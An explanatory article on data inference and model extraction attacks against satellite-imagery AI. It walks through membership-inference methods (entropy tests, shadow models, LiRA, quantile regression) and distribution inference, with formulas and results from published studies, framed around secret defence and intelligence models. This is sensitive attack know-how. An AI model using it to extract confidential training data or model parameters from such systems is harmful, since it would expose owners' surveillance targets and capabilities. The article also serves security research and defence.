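# Data inference and model extraction against AI systems that analyse satellite imagery

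## How satellite-imagery AI works and what its owners keep secret

Data inference and model extraction are attacks that try to uncover what a machine-learning system contains. In data inference, an adversary learns whether a given image was in a model's training set, which region the set came from, or what its images looked like. In model extraction, the adversary builds a copy of the model from its outputs. Researchers developed both kinds of attack mainly on everyday photographs, text and tabular records. Far fewer experiments have used satellite imagery, although some owners of satellite models, including defence ministries and intelligence agencies, have strong reasons for secrecy.

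Satellite-imagery models learn from examples to turn images of the ground into labels, counts or maps. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) lists land-cover mapping, wildfire detection, poverty estimation and refugee-camp detection among their uses.

### From sensor to answer

Planet, a US company with a large fleet of imaging satellites, sells a feed of aircraft sightings at airfields around the world. Its PlanetScope satellites take the images at a resolution of 3.7 metres, so each pixel shows a patch of ground about that wide. The smallest aircraft that the product covers are 20 metres long, which is only five or six pixels, and a person marking aircraft by eye would make many mistakes.

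Planet works around this by using a sharper sensor. When one of its SkySat satellites photographs the same airfield within three minutes of a PlanetScope satellite, human labellers mark the aircraft on the SkySat image, and Planet transfers the marks to the coarser PlanetScope image. Planet's *Technical Specification* reports a training set of more than 15,000 labels, from hundreds of airfields over several years and in all seasons.

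Most models cannot process a whole satellite scene at once, so developers cut it into small square tiles that the model processes one at a time. Google's building detector for Africa, described in *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues, 2021), used tiles of 600 by 600 pixels at 50 centimetres per pixel, so each tile covered 300 by 300 metres of ground. The training set held 99,902 tiles, on which labellers had outlined 1.67 million buildings. The labellers followed written rules, which told them, for instance, to outline the dwellings in a family compound but leave out small outbuildings such as grain stores. Labels therefore reflect what a model's owner cares about as well as what is on the ground.

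During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the model on the tiles and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns pixels into answers, until the answers come close to the labels. The owner then fixes the parameters and runs the model on new scenes. For every aircraft that Planet's detector finds, the subscriber receives a record with the aircraft's position and estimated size, the time of the image, the source scene's identity, cloud cover and sun angle, the model version, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Planet's sample values describe an aircraft about 39 metres long with a score of 0.805, in a scene from 9 February 2026 whose coordinates cover much of Tehran.

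### What the different models return

The aircraft detector is an object detection model, which draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. A classification model is simpler and returns one label for the whole tile, such as "airport", usually with a score for every possible label.

Segmentation models work pixel by pixel. Google's building detector gives each pixel a confidence score for belonging to a building. Software then keeps the pixels above a chosen threshold and joins neighbouring ones into separate buildings, some only six pixels across. A lower threshold finds more buildings but also picks up more rocks and trees that look like buildings. The raw scores for every pixel therefore give an outsider much more information than the finished outlines do.

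An embedding model returns a list of numbers that summarises an image, a pixel or a place. The individual numbers mean nothing to a reader, but similar places get similar lists, and a customer can train a small model on them to find airfields or crops without handling the images. Some of the information in these lists is geographic by design. Before training their model on buildings, Sirko and colleagues experimented with training it on a million unlabelled tiles to predict which part of Africa each tile came from and how bright the place was at night. They reasoned that a model could do this well only by picking up regional differences in vegetation and architecture. Such training can also leave information about location in a model advertised for a different task.

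### Loss, confidence and overfitting

Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, and that measure is the loss. For a single pixel in the building detector, the main part of the loss is

loss = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

where y is the label (1 for building, 0 for anything else) and ŷ is the model's confidence that the pixel is building. On a true building pixel only the first term counts. A confidence of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, a confidence of 0.60 gives 0.51, and a confidence of 0.05 gives 3.0, so the penalty for a confident mistake is steep. The algorithm adds up the losses over the pixels, giving extra weight to the edges of neighbouring buildings, and changes the parameters in whatever direction lowers the total.

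Training directly reduces a model's error only on the images in its training set. Suppose one training tile shows a grey transport aircraft half in the shadow of a hangar, and the detector at first gives it a score of 0.55. Repeated passes through the training set raise that score to 0.97. Part of the gain comes from learning features that all such aircraft share, such as swept wings. The rest comes from learning details specific to that tile, such as the outline of the shadow. A similar aircraft elsewhere benefits only from the shared features and might score 0.85. This gap between a model's performance on its training images and its performance on new ones is called overfitting, and it is the main reason models tend to give higher confidence to images from their training set.

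Most data inference starts from that difference. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes one of the most widely used methods, which checks whether the loss on an image falls below a threshold. In *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*, Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026) used the confidence of scene classifiers to tell training images from others in two public collections of overhead imagery, and did better than guessing.

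Developers try to limit overfitting because they want the model to work on new scenes. Sirko and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured each tile, so that the model was rarely trained on exactly the same picture twice. This probably narrows the gap between the model's performance on training data and on new data, but may be unable to close it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Vitaly Feldman that, when data contain many rare cases, a model must memorise some training labels to reach nearly the best possible accuracy on new data. An airfield with an unusual layout that appears once in a training set looks like such a case, though nobody has proved the result for satellite imagery.

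The signal is also statistical, so individual images can be exceptions. The Google team examined the training tiles on which their model still had a high loss and found signs that some of the labels were wrong. The high loss makes these tiles look as if they were not in the training set, although they were.

### What there is to hide

The training images themselves may be secret. Anyone can buy a commercial image of an airport, but an image from a reconnaissance satellite shows how much detail the sensor can resolve and which wavelengths it detects. Shadows, snow and crops narrow down when the image was taken, and a set of such images would show how often the satellite returns. Planet's labelling method adds a less obvious risk, because an agency could use it to train a model to analyse commercial images with labels taken from a classified sensor. Even though the images would not be secret,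 the labels could mark objects that nobody could make out at commercial resolution.

Labels and locations also show what the owner watches. Sirko and colleagues published a map of where their training tiles came from, with concentrations in East and West Africa, without harm to themselves. For an intelligence service, the same map would be close to a list of targets. A category for one type of mobile missile launcher reveals more than a broad category such as "aircraft", because an adversary could infer that the owner is looking for that launcher and has enough pictures of it to train a model.

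An adversary may care most about what the model can and cannot detect. Planet reports a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.78 for aircraft of at least 20 metres, which means that about 13 in every 100 detections are false alarms and the detector misses about 22 in every 100 aircraft. The size limit excludes fighters such as the F-16, which is about 15 metres long. The precision and recall figures are averages over a worldwide test set. Someone who wants to hide a transport aircraft would find it more useful to know how recall changes with snow, haze, a low sun or a coat of paint, so an owner has good reason to keep those figures private.

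The parameters are valuable in themselves because producing them means paying for images, labelling and computing. Anyone who holds them can also use them to learn the other secrets, because they can measure the model's blind spots in private, on as many images as they like.

### How outsiders get access

Researchers classify adversaries by their access to a model. An adversary with black-box access sees only outputs, whether scores, bare labels or published products, while one with white-box access has the parameters and can run the model freely. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker more broadly, as one who also has the training data, but it makes no sense to assume this when the training data are what the attacker wants. They use "grey-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

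Black-box access usually comes through a paid interface. In the standard case, the customer submits any input and gets back a prediction. Planet's feed is narrower because the subscriber chooses an area and Planet runs the detector on its own scenes, which makes it awkward to test a particular image from elsewhere. But subscribers get the underlying imagery along with the detections, and these pairs are the data needed to train a surrogate model, a copy that imitates the original. Subscribers can also check the images for aircraft that the detector missed.

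Anyone can download a published map, and the publisher cannot limit or log how people use their copies. Google's *Open Buildings V3 Polygons* contains 1.8 billion detected buildings across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, each with its outline and a confidence score. This gives an adversary many outputs to work with, but it is weaker access than an interface that can be queried on demand, because each building has only one fixed answer and the adversary must find matching imagery elsewhere. Published embeddings, such as Google's AlphaEarth dataset, carry more information about each place than a building outline does.

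Joint training gives partners a possible route of attack. In federated learning, each party keeps its images and shares only model updates or features. In the standard procedure, as Duong and colleagues describe it, a server sends the current parameters to every participant, each participant trains them further on its own images and returns the result, and the server averages the results and starts again. Every participant has white-box access to the shared model in each round, and the server sees how each participant's images changed the parameters. In a variant that sends less data, participants share only the average embedding of each class. On one of the team's datasets, this cut the traffic from about 9 gigabytes to about 2 megabytes, which leaves an eavesdropper much less to study.

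Companies have also begun to run models on satellites. On 25 March 2026, Planet (2026) ran an aircraft detector on a small Nvidia computer aboard its Pelican-4 satellite, 500 kilometres above the airport at Alice Springs in Australia. The company reports that this early model is 80 per cent accurate on raw imagery. A computer in orbit is hard to reach physically, but the model's parameters pass through ground systems on the way up, and copies normally stay there. In *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, Shigol, Peled and colleagues rate how easily an attacker can reach each part of a satellite system on a scale up to 1, giving 1.0 to user equipment, 0.7 to ground systems and 0.4 to the payload, the part of the satellite that carries the camera. These scores are rules of thumb for comparison, not measurements. An adversary can more easily capture a drone or field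 terminal with a model inside. Even if the parameters are in protected memory, the hardware may leak them. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the devices running them.

Theft is the most complete way to obtain a model. An insider or intruder who copies the parameter file gains white-box access and can run unlimited queries without the owner logging them. The file does not store the training images themselves, so the adversary still has to infer them.

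### Confidentiality and integrity

All of these attacks threaten confidentiality, meaning that they extract information the system's owner wanted to keep secret. Attacks on integrity instead make the system give wrong answers, either through poisoning (tampering with the training data or the model) or through evasion (altering an object or image so that a trained model analyses it incorrectly). In the NIST taxonomy, confidentiality attacks are called "privacy compromise" and include membership inference (deciding whether a given image was in the training set), reconstruction, property inference (also called distribution inference) and model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues explain that their field says "privacy" where traditional computer security says "confidentiality", so the term applies even to images that contain no personal information, such as pictures of an airfield. Each kind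 of attack can help with the other. An adversary with a good copy of an aircraft detector can test camouflage on the copy before painting anything, and Wang and Luan's *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites work in which poisoning a model made membership inference against it easier.

Security research on satellite imagery has so far focused more on integrity than on confidentiality. Of the five topics in the review by Xu and colleagues, only federated learning is about keeping data confidential. In 2021 F-Secure, a Finnish security company, published a threat analysis of a service that counts cars in satellite images of car parks, and considered only ways of making the counts wrong. Shigol and colleagues conclude that membership inference poses less practical risk to satellite systems than attacks on integrity do. That may well be true of the five applications they scored,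 which deal with jamming, radio beams, frequency allocation, network traffic and spacecraft health. But none of the five analyses images of the ground, and in systems that do, the training data can be the most sensitive part.

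## Testing whether an image was in the training set

In membership inference, the adversary already holds an image and wants to know whether the owner trained the target model on it. The answer can be valuable even though the adversary learns nothing new about the image. If the image shows an airfield, a positive result means the owner had that image and thought the airfield worth labelling. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) add in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that stronger attacks, which recover training examples, build on reliable membership tests.

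Researchers study these tests through a game. A referee trains a model on a random set of images, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an image from that set or a fresh image of the same kind. The attacker also receives the image's correct label, may query the model, and has to work out whether the image was in the training set. Guessing is right half the time, so a higher success rate means that the model leaks something about its training set. The game favours the attacker because half of the candidate images come from the training set, and those are exact copies of the training images. An attacker targeting a model trained on a secret archive is unlikely to have either advantage.

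### Entropy tests and shadow models

A model that has trained on an image tends to put nearly all its confidence on one label. The entropy test measures how widely the confidence is spread:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the confidence score for label i. Suppose a scene classifier knows three labels, airport, port and farmland, and returns scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The entropy is about 0.15. Scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an entropy of about 1.03. The adversary picks a threshold and counts every image below it as a member.

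This test ignores whether the answer is right. If the picture with the scores 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 actually shows a port, the entropy is still 0.15, although such a confident mistake suggests that the model never trained on the picture. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, therefore proposed a modified entropy that uses the true label y:

modified entropy = −(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ pᵢ log(1 − pᵢ), summed over every label i except y

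The result is about 0.001 if the picture shows an airport and about 7.2 if it shows a port. In the port case, the adversary correctly treats the picture as a non-member.

To choose a threshold, the adversary needs examples of how a model behaves on images that were in its training set and on images that were not. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, got these examples from shadow models. The adversary trains these models in roughly the same way as the target, on images of the same kind, and so knows exactly which images each one was trained on. Unlike a surrogate model, a shadow model doesn't have to reproduce the target's answers, as long as its outputs differ between training images and other images in a similar way to the target's. Shokri and colleagues used their shadow models to train a further model that identifies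 training images from the scores alone, and it worked against classifiers they had built with commercial services from Google and Amazon.

Song and Mittal found that a simple threshold often does as well as such a trained attacker. They set a separate threshold for each category, because models are more confident about some categories than others. This raised the share of correct guesses by up to 4 percentage points on a model trained on hospital records. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small everyday photographs, a threshold on the confidence score was right 73.7 per cent of the time, and a white-box attack that also used the model's parameters was right 74.3 per cent of the time. An adversary who steals the parameters may therefore be only slightly better at this test than one who can only query the model.

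### The likelihood ratio attack

A threshold works badly when some images are easier to classify than others. Almost any model will classify a tile of open water with high confidence, whether or not it trained on that tile, while a hazy airfield may get a mediocre score even after training. Carlini and colleagues tested a loss threshold on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten categories. The test identified membership correctly about 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, which the test rates as the most likely members, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. It was reliable only at the other extreme, where the 1 per cent of images with the highest loss were all non-members.

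Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, judges each image against its own history. To test one picture of an airfield, the adversary trains a set of shadow models on random selections of similar images, half of them with the picture included and half without it. Each shadow model then gives its confidence p in the picture's true label. Because confidences bunch up near 1, the adversary stretches them onto a scale without upper or lower limit:

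φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, and the values from many models form roughly a bell curve, or Gaussian. The adversary fits one Gaussian to the models trained with the picture and one to the models trained without it, and then queries the target model. The result of the test is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the observed value:

Λ = N(φ(p); μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ(p); μ_out, σ_out²)

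Here μ is the mean of each group and σ its spread (the standard deviation). Suppose the models trained with the picture have a mean of 4 and the others a mean of 2, which correspond to confidences of about 0.98 and 0.88, and both groups have a spread of 1. The target model returns a confidence of 0.989, or 4.5 on the stretched scale. That is 0.5 from one mean and 2.5 from the other. The height of a Gaussian with spread 1 falls with distance d as e^(−d²/2), so

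Λ = e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125) = e³ ≈ 20

The observed score is about 20 times as likely from a model that trained on the image as from one that did not. A score of 3, halfway between the means, would be equally likely from either model and so would give no information.

The full method requires the adversary to train new shadow models for every new batch of pictures. Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version that avoids this by using only models trained without the picture and measuring how unusual the target's score would be among them. In the example, only about 0.6 per cent of such models would score 4.5 or more. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the offline version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full method.

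The compute LiRA needs depends on the target model. The LiRA team took about six minutes to train one CIFAR model, so training 256 shadow models would take one machine about a day. Shadow models for a large satellite system would need far more compute. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, by Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, describes RMIA, a related test that needs less compute. RMIA also compares the image with other images from the same population, and it can work with a single reference model.

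### Two ways to measure success

Every test of this kind gives an image a score, and the adversary flags the image as a member of the training set if the score is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members flagged by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises all possible thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the scores form two Gaussians, it has a simple formula, which Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, used to measure the exposure of single medical records:

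AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below x. The airfield picture, with means of 4 and 2, has an AUC of 0.92. Despite this high AUC, an adversary who tolerates only one false alarm per thousand non-members has to set the threshold at about 5.1, and only 14 per cent of the models trained with the picture score that high.

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent. An adversary who acts on the result needs to be right about the images that the test flags, but can tolerate missing many others. Average accuracy does not measure this. An attack that identifies a known 0.1 per cent of members with certainty and guesses about the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05 per cent of the time about everyone, but only the first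 is useful. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, LiRA's accuracy was 63.8 per cent and the loss threshold's was 59.4 per cent, but at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LiRA found 8.4 per cent of members and the loss threshold found none.

### Results on overhead imagery

The most direct evidence on overhead imagery comes from Duong and colleagues, who ran the entropy test, the modified entropy test and LiRA on two public collections in January 2026. UC-Merced has 2,100 images of 256 by 256 pixels in 21 categories, and the Aerial Image Dataset (AID) has 10,000 images of 600 by 600 pixels in 30 categories. The team set aside 30 per cent of each collection to check accuracy. They randomly split the rest into members and non-members 32 times, and trained a ResNet18, a small standard image classifier, on each set of members. Each of the 32 models was the target once, with the other 31 as its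 shadow models.

The team repeated this for eight training strategies. In central training, one computer holds all the images, while in local training each participant trains alone. The other six are forms of federated learning. For these, the team divided the members equally among 10 simulated participants for UC-Merced and 20 for AID. FedAvg is the standard averaging procedure, and FedProx adds a penalty that keeps each participant's parameters close to the shared ones. FedFT and FedProxFT share only features, as an average embedding for each class. FedFFT and FedMFT share both parameters and features.

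| Strategy | UC-Merced: accuracy | LiRA AUC | Members found at 0.1% false positives | AID: accuracy | LiRA AUC | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 97.1% | 0.785 | 8.71% | 93.4% | 0.689 | 7.12% |
| FedAvg | 87.3% | 0.695 | 7.55% | 84.4% | 0.600 | 6.30% |
| FedProx | 88.5% | 0.703 | 7.01% | 85.0% | 0.609 | 6.16% |
| FedFT | 90.3% | 0.653 | 6.53% | 74.6% | 0.580 | 5.90% |
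| FedProxFT | 89.2% | 0.641 | 6.80% | 75.4% | 0.583 | 6.16% |
| FedFFT | 92.5% | 0.626 | 6.53% | 87.2% | 0.597 | 6.34% |
| FedMFT | 93.8% | 0.649 | 6.60% | 86.0% | 0.611 | 6.17% |
| Local | 79.1% | 0.565 | 5.71% | 71.2% | 0.542 | 5.26% |

Central training leaks the most on both collections. LiRA's AUC on UC-Merced is 0.785 with central training, 0.695 with FedAvg and 0.653 with FedFT. The FedAvg result is still well above chance, which fits Knolle and colleagues' point about medical models that keeping data local does not protect against an attack on the finished model. Duong and colleagues tested only black-box access, but a real participant would have white-box access.

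The team concludes that privacy falls as accuracy rises. This holds for central and local training, the two extremes, but less well for the methods in between. On UC-Merced, FedMFT is 6.5 percentage points more accurate than FedAvg yet leaks less. On AID, it is slightly more accurate and leaks slightly more. FedFT, which shares only features, is almost 10 percentage points less accurate than FedAvg on AID.

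The results for local training are hard to interpret. Except for central training, every figure is an average over participants, and the paper does not specify whether the team tested each participant's model only on that participant's own images. If they used the whole set of members, nine in ten of the UC-Merced members had never been on the participant's computer, which alone would push the AUC towards 0.5.

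The results also support the warning about averages. On UC-Merced with central training, the entropy test has an AUC of 0.752, not far below LiRA's 0.785, but it identifies no members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LiRA's detection rate is always between 5 and 9 per cent. Even for local training on AID, where the AUC of 0.542 is close to chance, it is 5.26 per cent. If every image were equally exposed and the scores formed Gaussians of equal spread, that AUC would correspond to a detection rate of only about 0.2 per cent. A few unusual images may be very exposed while the rest are almost unexposed, or the measurement may be unstable. The UC-Merced pool holds 1,470 images, so a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent means at most one or two images per model. On AID, the detection rates of the two entropy tests vary between 0 and 1.8 per cent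 across strategies without a clear pattern, and the team gives no margins of error.

### What a real adversary could expect

The shadow models in this experiment favour the attacker. They share the target's design and training method, and their images come from the same small collection. An outsider would have to guess the design and find similar images elsewhere.

Drawing every training set from one pool also distorts the measurement. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that models trained on overlapping data resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. The two Gaussians therefore look too narrow and too easy to tell apart. If each training set uses a share r of the pool, the measured variance is about 1 − r times the true variance, or about half when each set uses half the pool. As a rough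 illustration, correcting for this half-pool case would lower an AUC of 0.785 for a single image to about 0.71. Jälkö and colleagues confirmed the bias on tissue images and census records, though their simple correction was sometimes too large. Duong and colleagues' figures probably have the same bias, but its size is unknown.

Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well on everyday photographs without this overlap, when the shadow models and the target had no images in common. However, the attacker's images still came from the same source as the target's, which is the harder condition to meet for a classified archive.

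Training that limits overfitting weakens the attack much more. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, attacked CIFAR-10 models using 256 shadow models for each. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LiRA found 10.3 per cent of members when the target had ordinary training. This dropped to 2.7 per cent with stronger measures against overfitting, and to 0.5 per cent when the model had also started from one trained on a larger collection. These changes also raised accuracy on new images from 93.6 to 97.0 per cent, which gives owners another reason to train this way. Google's building detector was trained on randomly altered tiles, so it had at least some of this protection.

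A real adversary also has to set the threshold without knowing which images were in the training set. Researchers usually use that knowledge to choose the threshold that gives the desired false positive rate on the target model. Jebreel and Sánchez set it using the shadow models instead. On the CIFAR-10 models with measures against overfitting, they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent and got 0.033 per cent on average, but the rate varied widely between targets.

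Even a small false positive rate does great damage when members are rare. Suppose an adversary has 10,000 candidate images, of which 100 were in the training set, and the test performs as LiRA did on the centrally trained UC-Merced models. It finds 8.71 per cent of the 100 members, or about 9. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 9,900 non-members, or about 10. So the adversary ends up with 19 images, more than half of them false alarms, and misses 91 members. In general,

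precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, π is the share of members among the candidates, and precision is the share of flagged images that really are members. In the example, precision is 47 per cent. If the threshold were slightly off and the false positive rate were 0.3 per cent, it would fall to 23 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to the airfield picture with a likelihood ratio of 20. If only 1 candidate in 100 is a member, the odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 20 gives a probability of about 17 per cent. But an adversary who already knows from other sources which sites the owner cares about could narrow the 10,000 candidates to 1,000 without losing any of the 100 members. The test would then raise about one false alarm, and precision would rise to 91 per cent. Membership inference is therefore more useful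 for confirming a suspicion than for searching an archive.

### Some images are far more exposed than others

Some images can be highly exposed even when an attack's average success is low. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets and measured how exposed each patient was. They took care to avoid overfitting, and their average attack results were close to guessing. Yet every dataset contained a few patients whose membership an attacker could determine almost perfectly. On a dataset of skin photographs, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model, but about 1 in 10 did with a much larger model first trained on everyday images. Patients from groups that were rare in the training data were often overrepresented among the most exposed records.

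If satellite models behave in the same way, the most exposed images would be those of unusual sites, such as the only shipyard of its kind in the training set. Intelligence agencies would probably most want to protect these images. The greater exposure of unusual sites is inferred from medical data, and Duong and colleagues' results cannot confirm it because they report only averages.

The adversary still has to find out which images are this exposed. Jebreel and Sánchez cite earlier work that repeated six attacks with different random choices in training. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, less than 40 per cent of the images flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. In Jebreel and Sánchez's own experiments, rankings of images by exposure were more stable than lists of flagged images, although the very top of the ranking still changed from run to run.

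### Segmentation and detection models

Duong and colleagues attacked classifiers, which give one set of scores for each image. Many satellite systems instead label individual pixels or draw boxes around objects. The early attacks on such models, from 2019 to 2022, predate much of the work on how to measure such attacks carefully.

He, Rahimian and colleagues (2019) made the first such attack on segmentation models in *Segmentations-Leak*, using street scenes. They found that a single pixel's score carried little information, so they combined many. They computed the loss at every pixel by comparing the model's output with the correct labels, then fed the resulting map to a classifier in patches. They averaged the classifier's outputs over many patches to judge whether the image was in the training set. They discarded patches on which the model was very confident, such as the middle of a road,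 because almost any model gets these right. Their loss maps did better than an earlier attack designed for classifiers, which reached an AUC of 0.672 when they adapted it to the same task.

In satellite images, patches of open desert or water would probably reveal little about whether an image was in the training set. Most of the signal would probably come from places that are hard to outline, such as the gaps between crowded buildings. An adversary would also need labels that match the owner's. For instance, Google's labellers left out grain stores, so an adversary who outlined them would compute a high loss even on tiles that were in the training set.

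Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis later tested medical scans as well as street scenes in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022). They concluded that segmentation models can be considerably more vulnerable than classifiers under some conditions. They also noted that a model with only two labels, such as building and background, can be harder to attack than one with many, because each additional label reveals more about the image.

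Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, drew an object detector's predicted boxes on a blank canvas and trained a classifier to tell from the drawing whether the image was in the detector's training set. The attack worked against both main types of detector. A customer of Planet's aircraft feed could make the same kind of drawing, but only for scenes that Planet has chosen to process.

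### Is it the image or the place?

It is usually clear whether two files show the same everyday photograph, but it is less clear with satellite images. Developers may cut a scene into overlapping tiles, so an adversary's tile may share half its ground with a training tile. Satellites also return to the same site repeatedly, so the archive may hold dozens of pictures of one runway. If the owner trained on Friday's picture and the adversary's test flags Tuesday's, the test has misidentified the image but correctly indicates that the training set included that runway. That result is still useful to an adversary who wants to know which places the owner watches.

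Privacy researchers have faced the same problem with people. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), which compares formal definitions of these attacks, describes user-level membership inference, in which the adversary must decide whether a whole group of records from one person was in the training set. This is easier than deciding about a single record, because each record in the group can provide evidence that the person's data was included. Replacing the person with a place gives a workable definition of place membership.

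*Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) distinguishes the subject of the data from the participant that holds it. The difference would matter for allied agencies that each photograph the same naval base. An attack aimed at one participant would test whether that agency's images were in the training set, while an attack aimed at the subject would test whether any agency's images of the base were.

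An adversary with several pictures of a site can test each one and combine the results. Pictures of the same runway are not independent evidence, because they share most of the details that a model could have memorised. Three pictures with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would therefore give a combined ratio lower than the 27 that independent evidence would give. Knolle and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each patient the score of their most exposed record.

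The overlap between image and place also makes experiments harder to interpret. If researchers take members and non-members from the same scenes, the non-members look much like the training tiles and the test appears weak, even if it identifies places well. If they take the non-members from another region or season, the test may succeed just by recognising that difference. Knolle and colleagues had a similar problem when they attacked two public chest X-ray models with RMIA and one ready-made reference model. They reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65, but the members and non-members came from different collections, and they warn against comparing these figures with standard results. Finding out which region a whole training set came from is a separate task with its own methods.

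### When the adversary lacks the image

An adversary will rarely have the exact classified image. The best substitute is usually a commercial picture of the same place, taken on another day, from another angle and at a lower resolution. Some medical evidence suggests that a partial match can be enough. Knolle and colleagues gave the attacker only one of the twelve signals in a heart recording, or only basic facts such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs. The attack generally got weaker, but some patients remained highly exposed. None of these experiments used two pictures of the same place from different sensors, so they show only that an exact copy is not always necessary.

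Shadow models are also harder to use when the adversary has no pictures of the kind of object in question. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation in order to check models for illegal images that auditors may not possess, but an adversary without pictures of a rare missile launcher has the same problem. A shadow model that was not trained on a category gives it almost no confidence. By comparison, any reasonable score from the target model looks like proof that the image was in the training set, so the attacker raises false alarms.

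The team removed one of the 20 broad categories in CIFAR-100 from the attacker's data, ran LiRA with 16 shadow models, and repeated this for every category. Among images from the missing category, LiRA found on average 1.4 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, hardly better than the 1 per cent that random flagging would find.

Another method, quantile regression, did better. The attacker queries the target model with images that were not in its training set and records its confidence about each. The attacker then trains one additional model to predict, from the image alone, a confidence level that only 1 per cent of such images would exceed. The training penalty for predicting too low is 99 times as large as for predicting too high, which pushes the predictions towards that level. If the target is more confident about a new image than the predicted level, the attacker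 flags the image as a member of the training set. The method needs no shadow models, and the version that Thaker and colleagues used does not need the true label either, because it measures confidence as the gap between the target's two highest scores.

Quantile regression found 3.8 per cent of members in the missing categories of CIFAR-100. It did equally well on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, when the attacker had examples from only 100 of the 1,000 categories. On a third collection, CINIC-10, it had only a small advantage over LiRA. The experiments removed categories of everyday objects but kept the same kind of camera. A classified satellite sensor would change the images as well as the objects in them. The detection rates are also low for practical use. With 100 members among 10,000 candidates, a test that finds 3.8 per cent of members at a false positive rate of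 1 per cent would correctly identify about 4 members and produce 99 false alarms.

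## Inferring where the imagery came from

In distribution inference, also called property inference, an adversary tries to learn a property of the whole training set, such as the region it covers, the sensor, the season or the share of tiles with snow. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, distinguish this from membership inference, which concerns particular records rather than the source from which the trainer drew them all. The adversary therefore needs images that resemble the training images, but none of the originals.

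Inferring where a model's training images came from is easily confused with inferring which place an embedding describes, but the two are separate problems. An embedding model can summarise places all over the world, including many that it never trained on. Someone who obtains an embedding and works out which place it describes therefore learns nothing about where the training images came from, and knowing the training region does not locate an embedding.

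### How the attack works

Suri and Evans define distribution inference as a game. Both sides know a broad population of data, such as satellite tiles of airfields, and two ways of selecting from it, such as keeping only tiles from Brazil or only tiles from China. The trainer picks one at random, draws a training set and trains a model. The adversary gets access to the model and has to name the country. The adversary's advantage is

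advantage = |Pr(guess Brazil, if the tiles came from Brazil) − Pr(guess Brazil, if they came from China)|

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an adversary who is always right. The adversary chooses the candidates, so the attack can only test a hypothesis that somebody has already thought of.

The simplest method is the loss test. The adversary runs the model on fresh, labelled images from each candidate source and picks the source on which the model does better. This fails if one source's images are easier for any model, whatever it was trained on. Suri and Evans's threshold test corrects for this difference in difficulty. The adversary trains some models on each source, finds the test images on which the two groups of models differ most in accuracy, and sets a cut-off between the groups' accuracies.

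A stronger attack, from Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, compares confidence scores. The adversary trains shadow models on each candidate and runs them on the same images as the target model. The distance between a shadow model's scores and the target's is the KL divergence:

D = Σ N_c log(N_c / M_c)

where N_c is the shadow model's confidence in label c and M_c is the target's. Suppose the target gives a tile a score of 0.9 for "building" and 0.1 for "no building". A shadow model trained on Rio de Janeiro gives 0.85 and 0.15, and one trained on Las Vegas gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.012 for the Rio model and 0.31 for the Las Vegas model, so this tile points to Rio. The adversary averages over many tiles and takes a vote over many pairs of shadow models.

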